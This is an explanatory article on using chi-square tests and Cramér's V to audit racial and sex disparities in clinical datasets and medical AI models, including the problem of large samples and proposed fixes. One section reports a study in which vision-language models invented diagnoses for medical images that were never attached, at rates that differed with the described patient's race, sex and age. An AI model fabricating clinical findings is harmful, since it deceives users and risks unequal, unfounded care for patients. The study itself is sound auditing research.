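# Chi-square tests on large clinical datasets: statistical significance, effect size and audits of racial and sex disparities

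## Tables of counts and the chi-square test

The chi-square test of independence is a statistical test for data that fall into categories, such as a patient's recorded sex or the presence of a diagnosis. The British statistician Karl Pearson introduced it in 1900, and medical researchers still use it widely to compare groups of patients. Auditors of medical artificial intelligence use it to check whether the data behind a model, or the model's results, differ between racial groups or between the sexes.

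Suppose a hospital plans to train a model to recognise a disease, and an auditor has 200 patient records. Each record gives the patient's sex and a diagnosis label, yes or no. The auditor wants to know whether the label depends on sex and begins by counting. The figures here are invented.

| | Label present | Label absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Men | 36 | 84 | 120 |
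| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A contingency table counts records by two categorical variables, here sex and label. This one has four cells, one for each combination. Dividing a group's labelled count by its row total gives the conditional prevalence, the share of that group's records that carry the label. It is written P(label | group), where the bar means "given". The conditional prevalence is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, for women and 36 out of 120, or 30%, for men. Dividing the women's labelled count by the column total instead shows that women make up 14 of the 50 labelled records, or 28%, but this share depends heavily on how many women the dataset contains.

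Sex and label are independent if the share of records with the label is the same in every group. The shares differ in these 200 records, but a sample this small would rarely show identical shares even if the label were unrelated to sex among all the hospital's patients, just as two people who each toss a coin 100 times seldom get the same number of heads. The auditor needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide.

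### From counts to a p-value

The chi-square test starts from the null hypothesis that sex and the label are independent, an assumption the data may give reason to reject. Of the 200 records, 50 (25%) carry the label. If sex made no difference, the expected counts would be 25% of the 80 women, or 20, and 25% of the 120 men, or 30. In general, a cell's expected count is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of records. For women with the label, this gives 80 × 50 / 200 = 20. The rule works because when two variables are independent, the probability of any combination of their values is the product of the two separate probabilities.

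The chi-square statistic measures how far the observed counts lie from the expected ones. With O for an observed count and E for an expected count, it is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where Σ means "add up over all the cells". Every cell in the example misses its expected count by six, in one direction or the other.

| Cell | Observed | Expected | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, label present | 14 | 20 | 1.8 |
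| Women, label absent | 66 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Men, label present | 36 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Men, label absent | 84 | 90 | 0.4 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 4.0 |

Squaring the differences between observed and expected counts stops shortfalls from cancelling excesses. Each square is then divided by the expected count because a difference of six records is more surprising when the auditor expected 20 than when the auditor expected 90.

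Whether 4.0 is a large value depends on the shape of the table, because a table with more cells has more places for chance discrepancies to add to the statistic. The degrees of freedom account for this. They equal (number of rows − 1) × (number of columns − 1), which is 1 for a two-by-two table. Once the row and column totals are fixed, the auditor needs only one cell, say the 14 women with the label, to work out the other three by subtraction. The example in *USP* (2021), a paper on tests of independence, is a table of four marital statuses by five levels of education, which has 12 degrees of freedom. *The chi-square test of independence* (McHugh, 2013) shows that a statistic of 12.35 is strong evidence against independence with 1 degree of freedom but practically none with 12.

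The last step is to convert the statistic into a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large if the variables were independent and the test's assumptions held. With 1 degree of freedom, the chi-square statistic behaves like the square of a number drawn from the standard bell curve. A statistic of at least 4.0 therefore corresponds to a draw at least two standard deviations from the centre in either direction, which happens about 4.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.046. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and by that standard the auditor narrowly rejects independence. If one more of the 80 women had carried the label, the statistic would have been 3.2 and the p-value 0.07.

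The calculation of a p-value assumes that the groups do not differ, so the result cannot be the probability that they do not differ. People often misread it this way. McHugh's tutorial, otherwise a clear guide to the arithmetic, treats a p-value of 0.0011 as a 1.1 in 1,000 chance that there is really no difference between the groups. That probability also depends on how likely independence was before the test. Suppose the auditor tests 100 labels, 90 of which are truly independent of sex, and the test detects half of the 10 real associations. At the 0.05 threshold, chance will produce about 4.5 false findings alongside the 5 true ones. Nearly half of the results with p-values below 0.05 would then be false.

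### The assumptions

The p-value is reliable only if the test's conditions hold. For hospital data, the most important condition is that the records are independent of one another, which is different from the independence of the two variables. Each patient should appear only once, in one cell, and McHugh rules out the test for repeated measurements of the same people and for related pairs such as parents and children. Hospital datasets often contain several images or visits per patient, and an auditor who counts each one as a separate patient breaks this condition.

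The cells must also hold counts. If the auditor entered the example's percentages into the formula, the statistic would be 4.3, as though the hospital had sampled 100 women and 100 men.

Expected counts must also be large enough, because the chi-square distribution only approximates the statistic's true distribution, and the approximation is poor when expected counts are very small. McHugh accepts a table if at least 80% of the cells have an expected count of 5 or more and none falls below 1, while OpenAnesthesia's *Chi-Square Test*, a teaching page for anaesthetists, requires at least 5 in every cell. MedCalc's *Chi squared test*, part of a statistical program's handbook, also gives the stricter rule and warns that p-values from sparse tables tend to be too small. Both rules apply to expected counts, so an observed count of zero does not by itself rule out the test. For a small two-by-two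 table, the usual substitute is Fisher's exact test, which computes the probability directly rather than approximating it.

Finally, the auditor must fix the categories before looking at the results. Race, age band and diagnosis can all be grouped in many ways, and trying several groupings and reporting the one with the largest statistic makes a false positive more likely. If the variables are truly independent, twenty unrelated tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Regroupings of the same patients overlap, so the chance is lower and harder to calculate, but it is still above the 5% that the auditor would be claiming.

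### Direction, size and cause

A significant result means that the data fit poorly with independence, but it does not give the direction of the association. Suppose that 26 women and 24 men had carried the label instead of 14 and 36. The totals and expected counts would be the same, every cell would still differ from its expected count by six, and the statistic would still be 4.0, but women would now have the higher prevalence, 32.5% against 20%. In larger tables, the statistic also does not show which groups differ. To find out, McHugh recommends looking at each cell's contribution to the sum. In her example, a table with three outcomes from a study of a vaccine against pneumococcal pneumonia, almost all of the statistic came from pneumococcal pneumonia, which 23 of 92 unvaccinated employees and 5 of 92 vaccinated employees caught.

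The p-value also does not measure how strong an association is, because it depends on the number of records as well as on the gap between the groups. To measure that strength, an auditor needs an effect size, which does not grow merely because more records are added.

The auditor cannot determine the cause of the difference from these counts. Men in the invented hospital might have the disease more often, they might be older than the women, or their doctors might be quicker to order the examination that finds it. Any of these explanations could produce the same four counts. OpenAnesthesia states that the test establishes neither the magnitude nor the cause of an association, yet the same page later describes a significant result as a sign that the variables "influence each other in some manner", which is more than any table of counts can support. The auditor's finding can be called a disparity,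 a neutral term for a difference in some rate between demographic groups that implies nothing about its cause.

### Inputs, labels and outputs

An auditor of a medical model can build such a table from the model's inputs, labels or outputs. An input is a variable, text or image that the model receives, such as a blood pressure reading or a chest radiograph. A label is the recorded answer that the model is trained to predict or is scored against. An output is what the model produces, usually a probability of disease, which the hospital may turn into a category by flagging every patient above some threshold. Race or sex can be associated with any of the three, and the reasons for concern differ.

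A model whose inputs reveal a patient's group may treat the groups differently. Some inputs state the group explicitly. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor. Other inputs reveal it implicitly. For example, some models can predict a patient's race from a chest radiograph in which people can see no sign of it.

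A label in a clinical dataset may partly reflect how staff treated or described the patient, and a model that learns to predict such a label accurately will also reproduce any disparity in it. For example, a model could learn to predict the triage scores that emergency departments give arriving patients to rate their urgency. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) examined how triage scores and hospital admission at one US emergency department varied with patients' gender, race or ethnicity, and age.

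A model's outputs matter most directly to patients, and researchers usually compare the errors in those outputs across groups. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to detect disease in chest radiographs. They found that the true positive rate (the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share without it whom the model flags) differed between racial groups and between the sexes. Part of the gap disappeared when they corrected the test data for differences in the groups' make-up and in how common the conditions were.

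A finding at one of these points does not necessarily hold at the others. A model may receive an image that reveals race but not use that information. Glocker and colleagues add that even when a network's internal representation of an image contains information about race, the network may not use it to predict disease.

### How race and sex enter the record

The group variable in all these tables also comes from hospital data. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (2023) describes a teaching hospital in New York State where a registration clerk asks patients for their demographic details and types in the answers. The clerk has to remember to ask and feel comfortable doing so, and the patient has to be willing and able to answer. Employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs recorded race by observation until the department began to collect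 self-reports in 2003, according to Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006) in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*. A year later, only about 39% of its patients had reported anything other than "unknown" or "declined".

Recorded race and ethnicity can differ substantially from what patients or their parents report. In *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Klinger et al., 2026), records correctly identified 70.9% of patients who reported being Black, and correctly identified 98.8% of the other patients as not Black. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* (2023) reports that a children's emergency department had recorded the wrong race or ethnicity for 56 of 206 children, including every child whose parent chose "multiracial". The way sex was recorded is often less well documented. *A Critical Look at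 a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025) found that MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of records from a Boston hospital, described its gender field as genotypic sex in one place and administrative gender in another, and did not explain whether the entry came from an identity document, the patient or a staff member's impression.

### Three public datasets

Researchers outside a hospital can run these audits because a few hospitals have released very large sets of de-identified records. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 chest radiographs from 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients who visited the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The images date from 2011 to 2016. The labels come from a companion release, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available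 database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Two text-reading programs extracted the 14 labels, such as fracture and pneumonia, from the radiologists' reports.

CheXpert contains 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (*CheXpert*, 2019) wrote a rule-based program that reads each radiology report and marks each of 14 labels as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank. Stanford later added patients' self-reported race because, according to Stanford AIMI's *CheXpert Demo Data*, researchers had discovered that models can predict race from the images.

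The uncertain marks show why an auditor should settle the categories beforehand. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, is marked positive in 6.8% of the training studies and uncertain in 12.8%. Counting uncertain as present gives a prevalence of 19.6%, almost three times the prevalence when it is counted as absent, and the two choices may well lead to different conclusions about racial disparities.

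MIMIC-IV-ED covers about 425,000 stays in the same Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2019. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV-ED* that it includes vital signs, triage scores and the diagnoses that trained coders assigned after discharge for billing. A shared patient identifier links it to MIMIC-CXR, so researchers can match radiographs to patients' recorded race. MIMIC's *The edstays table* lists 33 categories for race, which is self-reported in MIMIC-IV-ED. A table of all 33 against a single yes-or-no diagnosis has 66 cells and 32 degrees of freedom. Even with 425,000 stays, some of those cells can have expected counts too small for the test. For example, if a category has 300 stays and 1% of patients receive the diagnosis, the expected count is 3.

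## Why the test almost always finds an association in very large datasets

An auditor who runs a chi-square test on several hundred thousand hospital records will nearly always reject independence, whatever label the table contains, because the test statistic is the strength of the association multiplied by the number of records.

### Chi-square as sample size times effect size

To separate these quantities, the auditor can replace the counts with shares of the whole table. In the invented hospital, 14 of the 200 records belonged to women with the label, a share of 0.07, where independence predicted 20 records, a share of 0.10. Let N be the number of records, p a cell's observed share and e its expected share. The observed count is then Np and the expected count Ne, so the cell adds

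(Np − Ne)² / Ne = N(p − e)² / e

to the statistic. Every cell has the same factor N, which can move outside the sum:

χ² = N w², where w² = Σ (p − e)² / e.

The quantity w depends only on the proportions in the table, so it is an effect size. In a two-by-two table it equals Cramér's V, a more widely reported measure. For the 200 records, w² is 4.0 / 200 = 0.02 and w is about 0.14. If the hospital had collected 2,000 records with the same percentages, w would still be 0.14, but the statistic would be 40 instead of 4.0, and the p-value would fall from 0.046 to about one in four billion.

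The same arithmetic applies to differences that few clinicians would notice. If two groups of equal size have conditional prevalences of 10.0% and 10.5%, w² is about 0.000068 and w is about 0.008.

| Records | Labelled in group A | Labelled in group B | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 525 of 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 of 50,000 | 5,250 of 50,000 | 6.8 | 0.009 |
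| 1,000,000 | 50,000 of 500,000 | 52,500 of 500,000 | 68 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The prevalence difference is half a percentage point in every row. It becomes significant at the 0.05 level once the dataset has about 56,500 records. With 425,000 records, the approximate number of stays in MIMIC-IV-ED, the chi-square statistic would be 29.

### Sampling variation and power

A real sample does not reproduce the population's percentages exactly, so the statistic varies from one sample to the next. With 1 degree of freedom and true independence, it behaves like Z², where Z is a draw from the standard bell curve. A true association moves the centre of that curve from zero to √N × w, where w is now the value in the population. The statistic then behaves like (Z + √N w)². Expanding the square gives Z² + 2Z√N w + N w². The first term averages 1 and the second averages zero, so the expected value is 1 + N w².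 For a table of any shape and a fairly weak association, it is approximately

degrees of freedom + N w².

Statisticians call N w² the noncentrality parameter. On average, chance adds an amount equal to the degrees of freedom to the statistic, and this amount does not grow with the dataset. If the true prevalences are 10.0% and 10.5%, the expected statistic is about 1.7 at 10,000 records, and chance accounts for more than half of it. At one million records, the expected statistic is 69, and chance still contributes only 1.

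The power of a test is the probability that it rejects independence when an association exists. For 80% power at the 0.05 level with 1 degree of freedom, the centre of the curve must lie 0.84 standard deviations beyond the cutoff of 1.96. This requires √N w = 2.80, or N w² = 7.85, so the auditor needs

N = 7.85 / w².

Detecting an association of w = 0.1 requires about 785 records, and detecting one of w = 0.01 requires about 78,500. Detecting a difference between prevalences of 10.0% and 10.5% requires about 115,500. The power to detect that difference is 13% with 10,000 records, 74% with 100,000 and practically 100% with one million. Larger tables need somewhat more data. For example, a table of five racial groups by a yes-or-no label has 4 degrees of freedom, which raises the constant from 7.85 to about 11.9.

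The same pattern holds beyond contingency tables. *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (Shalizi, 2015) shows that the usual test statistic for a mean grows with the square root of the sample size unless the true mean is exactly zero. The argument extends to any consistent test, meaning one whose false positive rate can be pushed towards zero while its power approaches 1. If there is any effect to detect, the p-value of such a test must shrink towards zero as the sample grows, usually exponentially. In the example of 10.0% and 10.5%, the p-value falls by a factor of ten with roughly every 68,000 additional records.

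### Berkson's argument

Critics of the test combine this mathematics with a claim about real data:

1. In hospital records, a label is almost never exactly as common in one demographic group as in another.
2. If the prevalences differ at all, the probability that the test rejects independence approaches 1 as the number of records grows.
3. With enough records, therefore, the test will reject independence for almost any label, and the auditor knows this before running it.
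4. A result that the auditor could have predicted without the data is little evidence about the data.

The statistician Joseph Berkson made an early version of this argument in 1938, in a passage that the anthology *Everything Is Correlated* reproduces. He was discussing the fit of a normal curve to a set of measurements, not a table of groups and labels. No real measurements follow the curve perfectly, so he predicted that with some 200,000 observations the chi-square p-value would be "small beyond any usual limit of significance". Statisticians agree that a large sample is better than a small one, so if they already know the result for a large sample, Berkson reasoned, there seems to be no use in testing a smaller one. He wrote that a test with a known result "is no test at all".

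Ronald Fisher, who did much to establish significance testing, had described the same property as an advantage. In 1935 he remarked that a larger experiment is more sensitive and can detect smaller departures from the null hypothesis (quoted in Spanos, 2023, *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*). Berkson returned to the subject in 1942 with an example from one of Fisher's books. A test had found a significant departure from a straight line, but Berkson looked at the graph and thought the line was as straight as biological data could be. Fisher replied that Berkson was trusting a subjective impression over an objective test. Spanos considers the example an unfortunate choice because it let Fisher avoid the general problem.

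Large digital datasets have since made the problem common. Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, surveyed information systems research, where samples often run well over 10,000 observations. Many of the papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a regression coefficient, which gives the direction of an association but not its importance. Lin, Lucas and Shmueli recommended several remedies and demonstrated them on more than 300,000 eBay camera sales. In a two-by-two table of 300,000 records, the chi-square test has an 80% chance of detecting an association of w = 0.005, which is weaker than the one between prevalences of 10.0% and 10.5%. An audit that lists every label with a p-value below 0.05, and notes only which group has it more often, repeats the practice they criticised. Cohen (1990), in *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, had already urged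 psychologists to determine the size of their effects rather than their statistical significance.

### Attributes that patients bring with them

The mathematics of power is not in dispute, so the argument depends on how rare exact independence is. The best-known evidence comes from psychology. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) describes a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high school students completed in 1966. Meehl and a colleague, David Lykken, cross-tabulated every pair of 15 variables, including sex, birth order, father's occupation, religious preference and leisure activities. All 105 chi-square tests were significant. When they split the leisure activities and school organisations into separate yes-or-no variables, they had 990 tables, and 92% of the tests were significant.

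In a second example from the same article, the Mayo Clinic gave a 550-item personality questionnaire to about 25,000 patients of each sex. Men and women differed significantly on 507 of the items, including "I like poetry" and "My hands and feet are usually warm enough". They may also have differed slightly on the other 43. For a statement that half of the patients endorse, a sample of 50,000 has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed smaller gaps.

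Meehl attributes these results to the many causes behind any human trait. A person's answer depends on genetic and environmental factors that are themselves correlated. Men and women would have exactly the same average only if all the differences in these factors cancelled out. Meehl calls the resulting background of associations the "crud factor" and insists that these associations are real, not false positives. The differences between men and women on the questionnaire ranged from a few percentage points to more than 30, so an auditor cannot dismiss an association merely because the dataset is huge.

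Medical data show a similar pattern. In *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes*, Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues (2007) examined 96 behavioural, social and physiological characteristics of 4,286 British women aged 60 to 79. Of the 4,560 possible pairs, 45% were correlated at the 0.01 level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The median size of these correlations was only 0.08. For two yes-or-no variables, a correlation of 0.08 equals a w of 0.08, which would produce a chi-square statistic of about 2,700 in a table of 425,000 records.

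Gene variants in the same women were a useful contrast, because parents pass them on largely at random. Davey Smith and colleagues compared 23 variants with the 96 characteristics and found 120 of the 2,208 pairs significant at the 0.05 level, where about 110 would be expected by chance. At the 0.0001 level, however, they found four associations, where 0.2 would be expected. Two were between variants and blood fats, and two were between the lactase gene and the temperature and rainfall where the women were born. With about 4,300 people, the study could also have missed many correlations below 0.04. Its results therefore support the view that most genes are nearly independent of most characteristics, but they cannot show exact independence.

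Recorded race and sex resemble the questionnaire variables more than the gene variants. Both are associated with age, income, place of residence and access to care, which can each affect how often a diagnosis appears in the record. Mistakes in recording race or assigning labels can create further associations. It is therefore safe to assume, as a working assumption, that exact independence almost never holds in routinely collected hospital data, though no finite dataset could prove that it fails for a particular label.

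### Attributes that the auditor assigns

The premise is much weaker when the attribute is assigned to patients rather than something they already have. Meehl exempted pure experiments for this reason, although Lykken and several graduate students thought the exemption too generous. If a hospital's software randomly divides patients into a training set and a test set, sex and set membership should be independent however many patients there are. A very small p-value would then suggest a fault in the software, so a large sample's sensitivity helps the auditor. Similarly, if a model does not receive race as an input, changing the race field alone cannot change its output.

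An auditor can also assign race or sex by writing it into a prompt. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, did this with three vision-language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded), which accept both images and text. The prompt said an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, but there was no image, so the models could either refuse or make up a diagnosis. Most prompts also described an invented patient, such as a 65-year-old white man. The descriptions combined two ages, two sexes and three racial terms (white, Black and brown), which made 12 conditions, and a thirteenth condition had no description.

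Vohra sent 11,700 requests, running each of 13 conditions 100 times for every combination of three models and three image types. For each combination, a chi-square test compared refusals and fabrications across the conditions, using 1,300 responses and 12 degrees of freedom. Six of the nine tests rejected independence after correction for multiple testing. Cramér's V equals w in a table with only two outcomes.

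| Model | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | V = 0.58 | Not testable | V = 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | V = 0.37 | V = 0.40 | V = 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | V = 0.20 | Not rejected | Not rejected |

The value of 0.92 is so high because Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses to the 65-year-old white man and refused nearly every other request about a mole. For brain MRI, Claude refused all 1,300 requests, so the share of fabrications was zero in every condition. The expected number of fabrications was also zero, so the chi-square formula would have required dividing by zero. Even this result does not prove exact independence, because 100 refusals out of 100 requests are compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 3%.

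The two tests that did not reject independence are also weaker evidence than they look. Gemini fabricated a diagnosis in only four of its 1,300 responses about moles, so the expected number of fabrications in each condition was 0.3, well below the minimum for a reliable chi-square test. The statistic from these counts is about 15.5, not far above the 12 that independence would produce on average. Gemini's X-ray result, which did reject independence, has the same problem because it seems to be based on about ten fabrications.

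Vohra reports V and argues that a sample of 1,300 makes the p-value alone uninformative. That goes too far for a table with 12 degrees of freedom. With adequate expected counts, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an association of about w = 0.12, so it could easily have missed a weak association. Vohra was still right to report V, but V does not identify which part of the description mattered. GPT-5.4 fabricated a mole diagnosis about half the time for each of the three racial terms, but only 19% of the time when the prompt had no description. Roughly half of that chi-square statistic seems to come from the condition without a description, not from differences between the described patients.

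### Stricter cutoffs

One proposed fix is to keep the test but require a smaller p-value as the sample grows. Spanos traces the idea to the statistician Erich Lehmann, who argued in 1958 that the significance level should fall as the power of the test rises. Some textbooks give a rule of thumb for this, and the version Spanos prints lowers the level from 0.05 at 100 observations to 0.00000001 at 200,000. In 1982, the statistician I. J. Good proposed multiplying the p-value by √(N / 100). With one million records, the multiplier is 100, so the p-value for prevalences of 10.0% and 10.5% would rise from 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which makes no practical difference.

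The Bonferroni correction, which Vohra applied to the nine tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. An auditor who tests 14 chest-radiograph labels would use 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. This limits the probability of any false positive among the 14 results. But the correction depends on the number of tests, not the number of records, so it cannot compensate as N grows.

A cutoff based on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does depend on N. The BIC scores a statistical model by how well it fits the data and subtracts a penalty of ln N, the natural logarithm of the sample size, for each parameter. A model that allows group and label to be associated has more parameters than a model of independence, and the number of extra parameters equals the degrees of freedom. The BIC therefore favours an association only if, approximately,

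χ² > degrees of freedom × ln N.

Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the chi-square cutoff for a two-by-two table with one million records is 13.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0002. Sociologists know BIC from Raftery's *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* (1995), which recommended it partly because ordinary tests so often reject useful models in large samples.

With any of these cutoffs, the problem returns once the sample is large enough. The table below compares four of them for two groups of equal size. The third column assumes an overall prevalence of 10%.

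| Rule | χ² cutoff at one million records | Smallest significant difference at one million records | Records needed to reject for 10.0% and 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 3.8 | 0.12 points | 56,500 |
| Bonferroni for 14 labels | 8.5 | 0.17 points | 125,000 |
| BIC | 13.8 | 0.22 points | 178,000 |
| p < 0.00000001 | 32.8 | 0.34 points | 483,000 |

The last rule is five million times stricter than the first, yet a dataset less than nine times as large is enough to satisfy it. The BIC cutoff grows only with the logarithm of N, while the statistic grows in direct proportion to N. A cutoff proportional to N would keep pace, but an auditor who sets one has to choose the smallest w that counts as important and should state that choice openly.

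The BIC can also disagree with the ordinary test. At 100,000 records, the example gives a statistic of 6.8. The p-value of 0.009 counts against independence, but the BIC favours independence because the statistic is below its cutoff of 11.5. Dennis Lindley drew attention to this kind of conflict in 1957, and statisticians now call it the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. In the example, the population prevalences do differ, so the BIC has selected a false model. That model might still be good enough for some purposes, but the BIC does not account for the clinical consequences of a half-point difference.

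### Severity

Spanos rejects adjusted cutoffs as ad hoc and proposes a severity assessment, which an auditor would carry out after the test. If the test has rejected independence, the auditor picks a possible difference, say 0.4 percentage points, and calculates the probability of a smaller test statistic than the one observed if the true difference were 0.4 points. If this probability is high, the claim that the true difference exceeds 0.4 points has passed a severe test.

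At 100,000 records, observed prevalences of 10.0% and 10.5% support, with a severity of 0.95, the claim that the true difference exceeds 0.18 percentage points. At one million records, the same prevalences support a difference of more than 0.40 percentage points at the same severity. The result describes the size of the difference more precisely as the dataset grows, which none of the cutoffs does.

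An auditor who reports confidence intervals already has the numbers that a severity assessment would give. In one of Spanos's examples, a sample of 100 has a mean of 2.726, and the claim that the true mean is above 2.562 has a severity of 0.8. The lower limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval is also 2.562, although Spanos interprets the two results differently.

The choice of severity level can also mislead. Spanos reanalyses an economic study with 24,730,930 observations, in which a coefficient of 0.004 had a standard error of 0.002. At a severity of 0.977, the data support almost no departure from zero, which Spanos attributes to the huge sample. But any estimate that is twice its standard error has a lower limit close to zero at that level, whatever the sample size. At a severity of 0.8, the same data support a coefficient above 0.0023. Even at a sensible level, the severity assessment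 cannot show whether a supported difference of 0.40 points is large enough to matter.

### The reply that the p-value is correct

Defenders of the test point out that it is working correctly, provided its assumptions hold. Two groups with prevalences of 10.0% and 10.5% are different, and with a million records the test correctly detects the difference. Spanos calls such results "spurious", but the word fits badly because the rejected hypothesis is false. The p-value measures how compatible the data are with exactly equal prevalences, but the auditor wanted to know how far apart the prevalences are and whether the gap matters.

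Gelman and Rubin (1995) made a similar reply to Raftery in *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research*. The dispute concerned a table of 113,556 records of fathers' and sons' occupations in 16 countries. A simple model reproduced the table well, but a chi-square test rejected the model. Gelman and Rubin considered the rejection informative because the model did not fit. They argued that the misfit's importance depended on the purpose of the analysis. It hardly affected overall predictions, but it mattered to anyone studying how individual countries departed from the common pattern. An audit for racial or sex disparities is closer to the second purpose, because it examines how particular groups depart from the overall rate.

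This reply is sound, but it does not justify the usual practice of treating a small p-value as a finding of bias. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann described the problem in 1954, in another passage that *Everything Is Correlated* reproduces. They wrote that researchers who test whether two populations have the same sex ratio do not believe the ratios could be exactly equal, and want to reject equality only if the difference is large enough to matter. Equivalence tests include that minimum difference in the null hypothesis.

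A simpler step is to report a confidence interval beside the p-value, as Shalizi recommends. With one million records, the 95% interval for the difference between 10.0% and 10.5% runs from about 0.38 to 0.62 percentage points. With 10,000 records, it runs from about −0.7 to 1.7 points. The smaller dataset is compatible with a much larger disparity than the one the million records establish, so its p-value of 0.41 does not show that the disparity is small or absent.

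A non-significant result can be useful in a very large dataset. With one million records, two equal groups and an overall prevalence of 10%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 percentage points. If the test does not reject independence, the auditor has reasonable evidence that any difference in prevalence is very small.

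## Cramér's V: what it measures and where it misleads

The effect size w, often called Cohen's w, is the square root of χ² / N. Researchers also report it in two related forms, phi and Cramér's V. In many papers on large clinical datasets, they report V beside the p-value and rely on V to separate important associations from trivial ones.

### Phi, w and V

Phi (φ) applies to two-by-two tables. To calculate it, an auditor can code each record as 0 or 1 for group and 0 or 1 for label, and take the ordinary correlation between the two columns. Let Δ be the prevalence difference written as a proportion, g the share of records that belong to one of the groups, and p the overall prevalence of the label. Then

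φ = Δ × √(g(1 − g)) / √(p(1 − p)).

In the invented hospital, Δ is 0.30 − 0.175 = 0.125, women make up 0.4 of the records, and the overall prevalence is 0.25. Phi is therefore 0.14, the same value as √(4.0 / 200). The two calculations agree because every cell's share of the table differs from its expected share by g(1 − g)Δ, which is 0.03 here, and the reciprocals of the four expected shares add up to 1 / [g(1 − g)p(1 − p)]. Squaring that difference and multiplying it by the sum of the reciprocals gives w², so w is the absolute value of phi. Phi's sign depends only on which group the auditor codes as 1.

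The quantity w works for a table of any shape, but its upper limit grows with the table. If m is the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller, w can reach √(m − 1). For five racial groups and five discharge outcomes, the limit is 2. Cramér's V, named after the Swedish statistician Harald Cramér, divides w by its limit so that the result always lies between 0 and 1:

V = w / √(m − 1) = √( χ² / (N(m − 1)) ).

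V is 0 when the two variables are independent and 1 when one completely determines the other. If either variable has only two categories, m − 1 is 1, so V equals w.

V is most useful when a table has too many categories for a single difference to describe it. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) describes two invented image classifiers that recognise doctors equally accurately for both sexes. One mistakes women for nurses and men for surgeons. Comparing accuracy doesn't reveal this, but V is high in a table of sex by predicted occupation for pictures of doctors. The paper's formula for V divides by the degrees of freedom instead of m − 1, where m is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. With two groups and nine predicted classes, it produces a value 2.8 times smaller than the usual formula, so anyone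 comparing V across papers should check the denominator.

### The correction for small samples

Because chance adds to the chi-square statistic, V is usually above zero in a sample even when the variables are independent. Bergsma (2013) proposed a correction in *A bias-correction for Cramér's V and Tschuprow's T*. For a table with r rows and k columns, it subtracts the average contribution of chance, (r − 1)(k − 1) / (N − 1), from χ² / N and replaces any negative result with zero. It also slightly reduces the numbers of rows and columns used in the final division. In simulations, the corrected V was more accurate than the ordinary one for tables larger than two by two, especially large tables with few records. The two versions were about equally accurate for two-by-two tables.

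The correction matters for an experiment like Vohra's, which had 13 conditions and 1,300 responses per test. It would lower V for Gemini's X-ray answers from 0.20 to 0.18. In a table of five racial groups by a yes-or-no label with 425,000 records, it would lower a V of 0.050 only to 0.0499. Sampling noise is therefore a minor problem for V in a very large dataset, unless the auditor divides the records into subgroups and some are small.

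### Cohen's benchmarks

Cohen suggested calling a w of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Many papers apply these numbers directly to V, which is correct only when one of the variables has two categories. When both have more than two, the equivalent values of V are lower.

| Categories in the smaller dimension | Small (w = 0.1) | Medium (w = 0.3) | Large (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
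| 3 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Cohen offered the benchmarks to behavioural scientists who had to choose a sample size and had no better guide, and he did not consider harm to patients in deriving them. He advised treating the three values as a general frame of reference and not taking them too literally. He thought researchers should instead develop a sense of magnitude for their own problem by writing out the proportions they expected and calculating w from them. He also cautioned that what seems subjectively to be the same degree of association can produce different values of w in tables of different sizes. For example, someone who regards a V of 0.40 as large is setting the threshold for a large w at 0.40 when the smaller dimension of the table has two categories, but at 0.89 when it has six.

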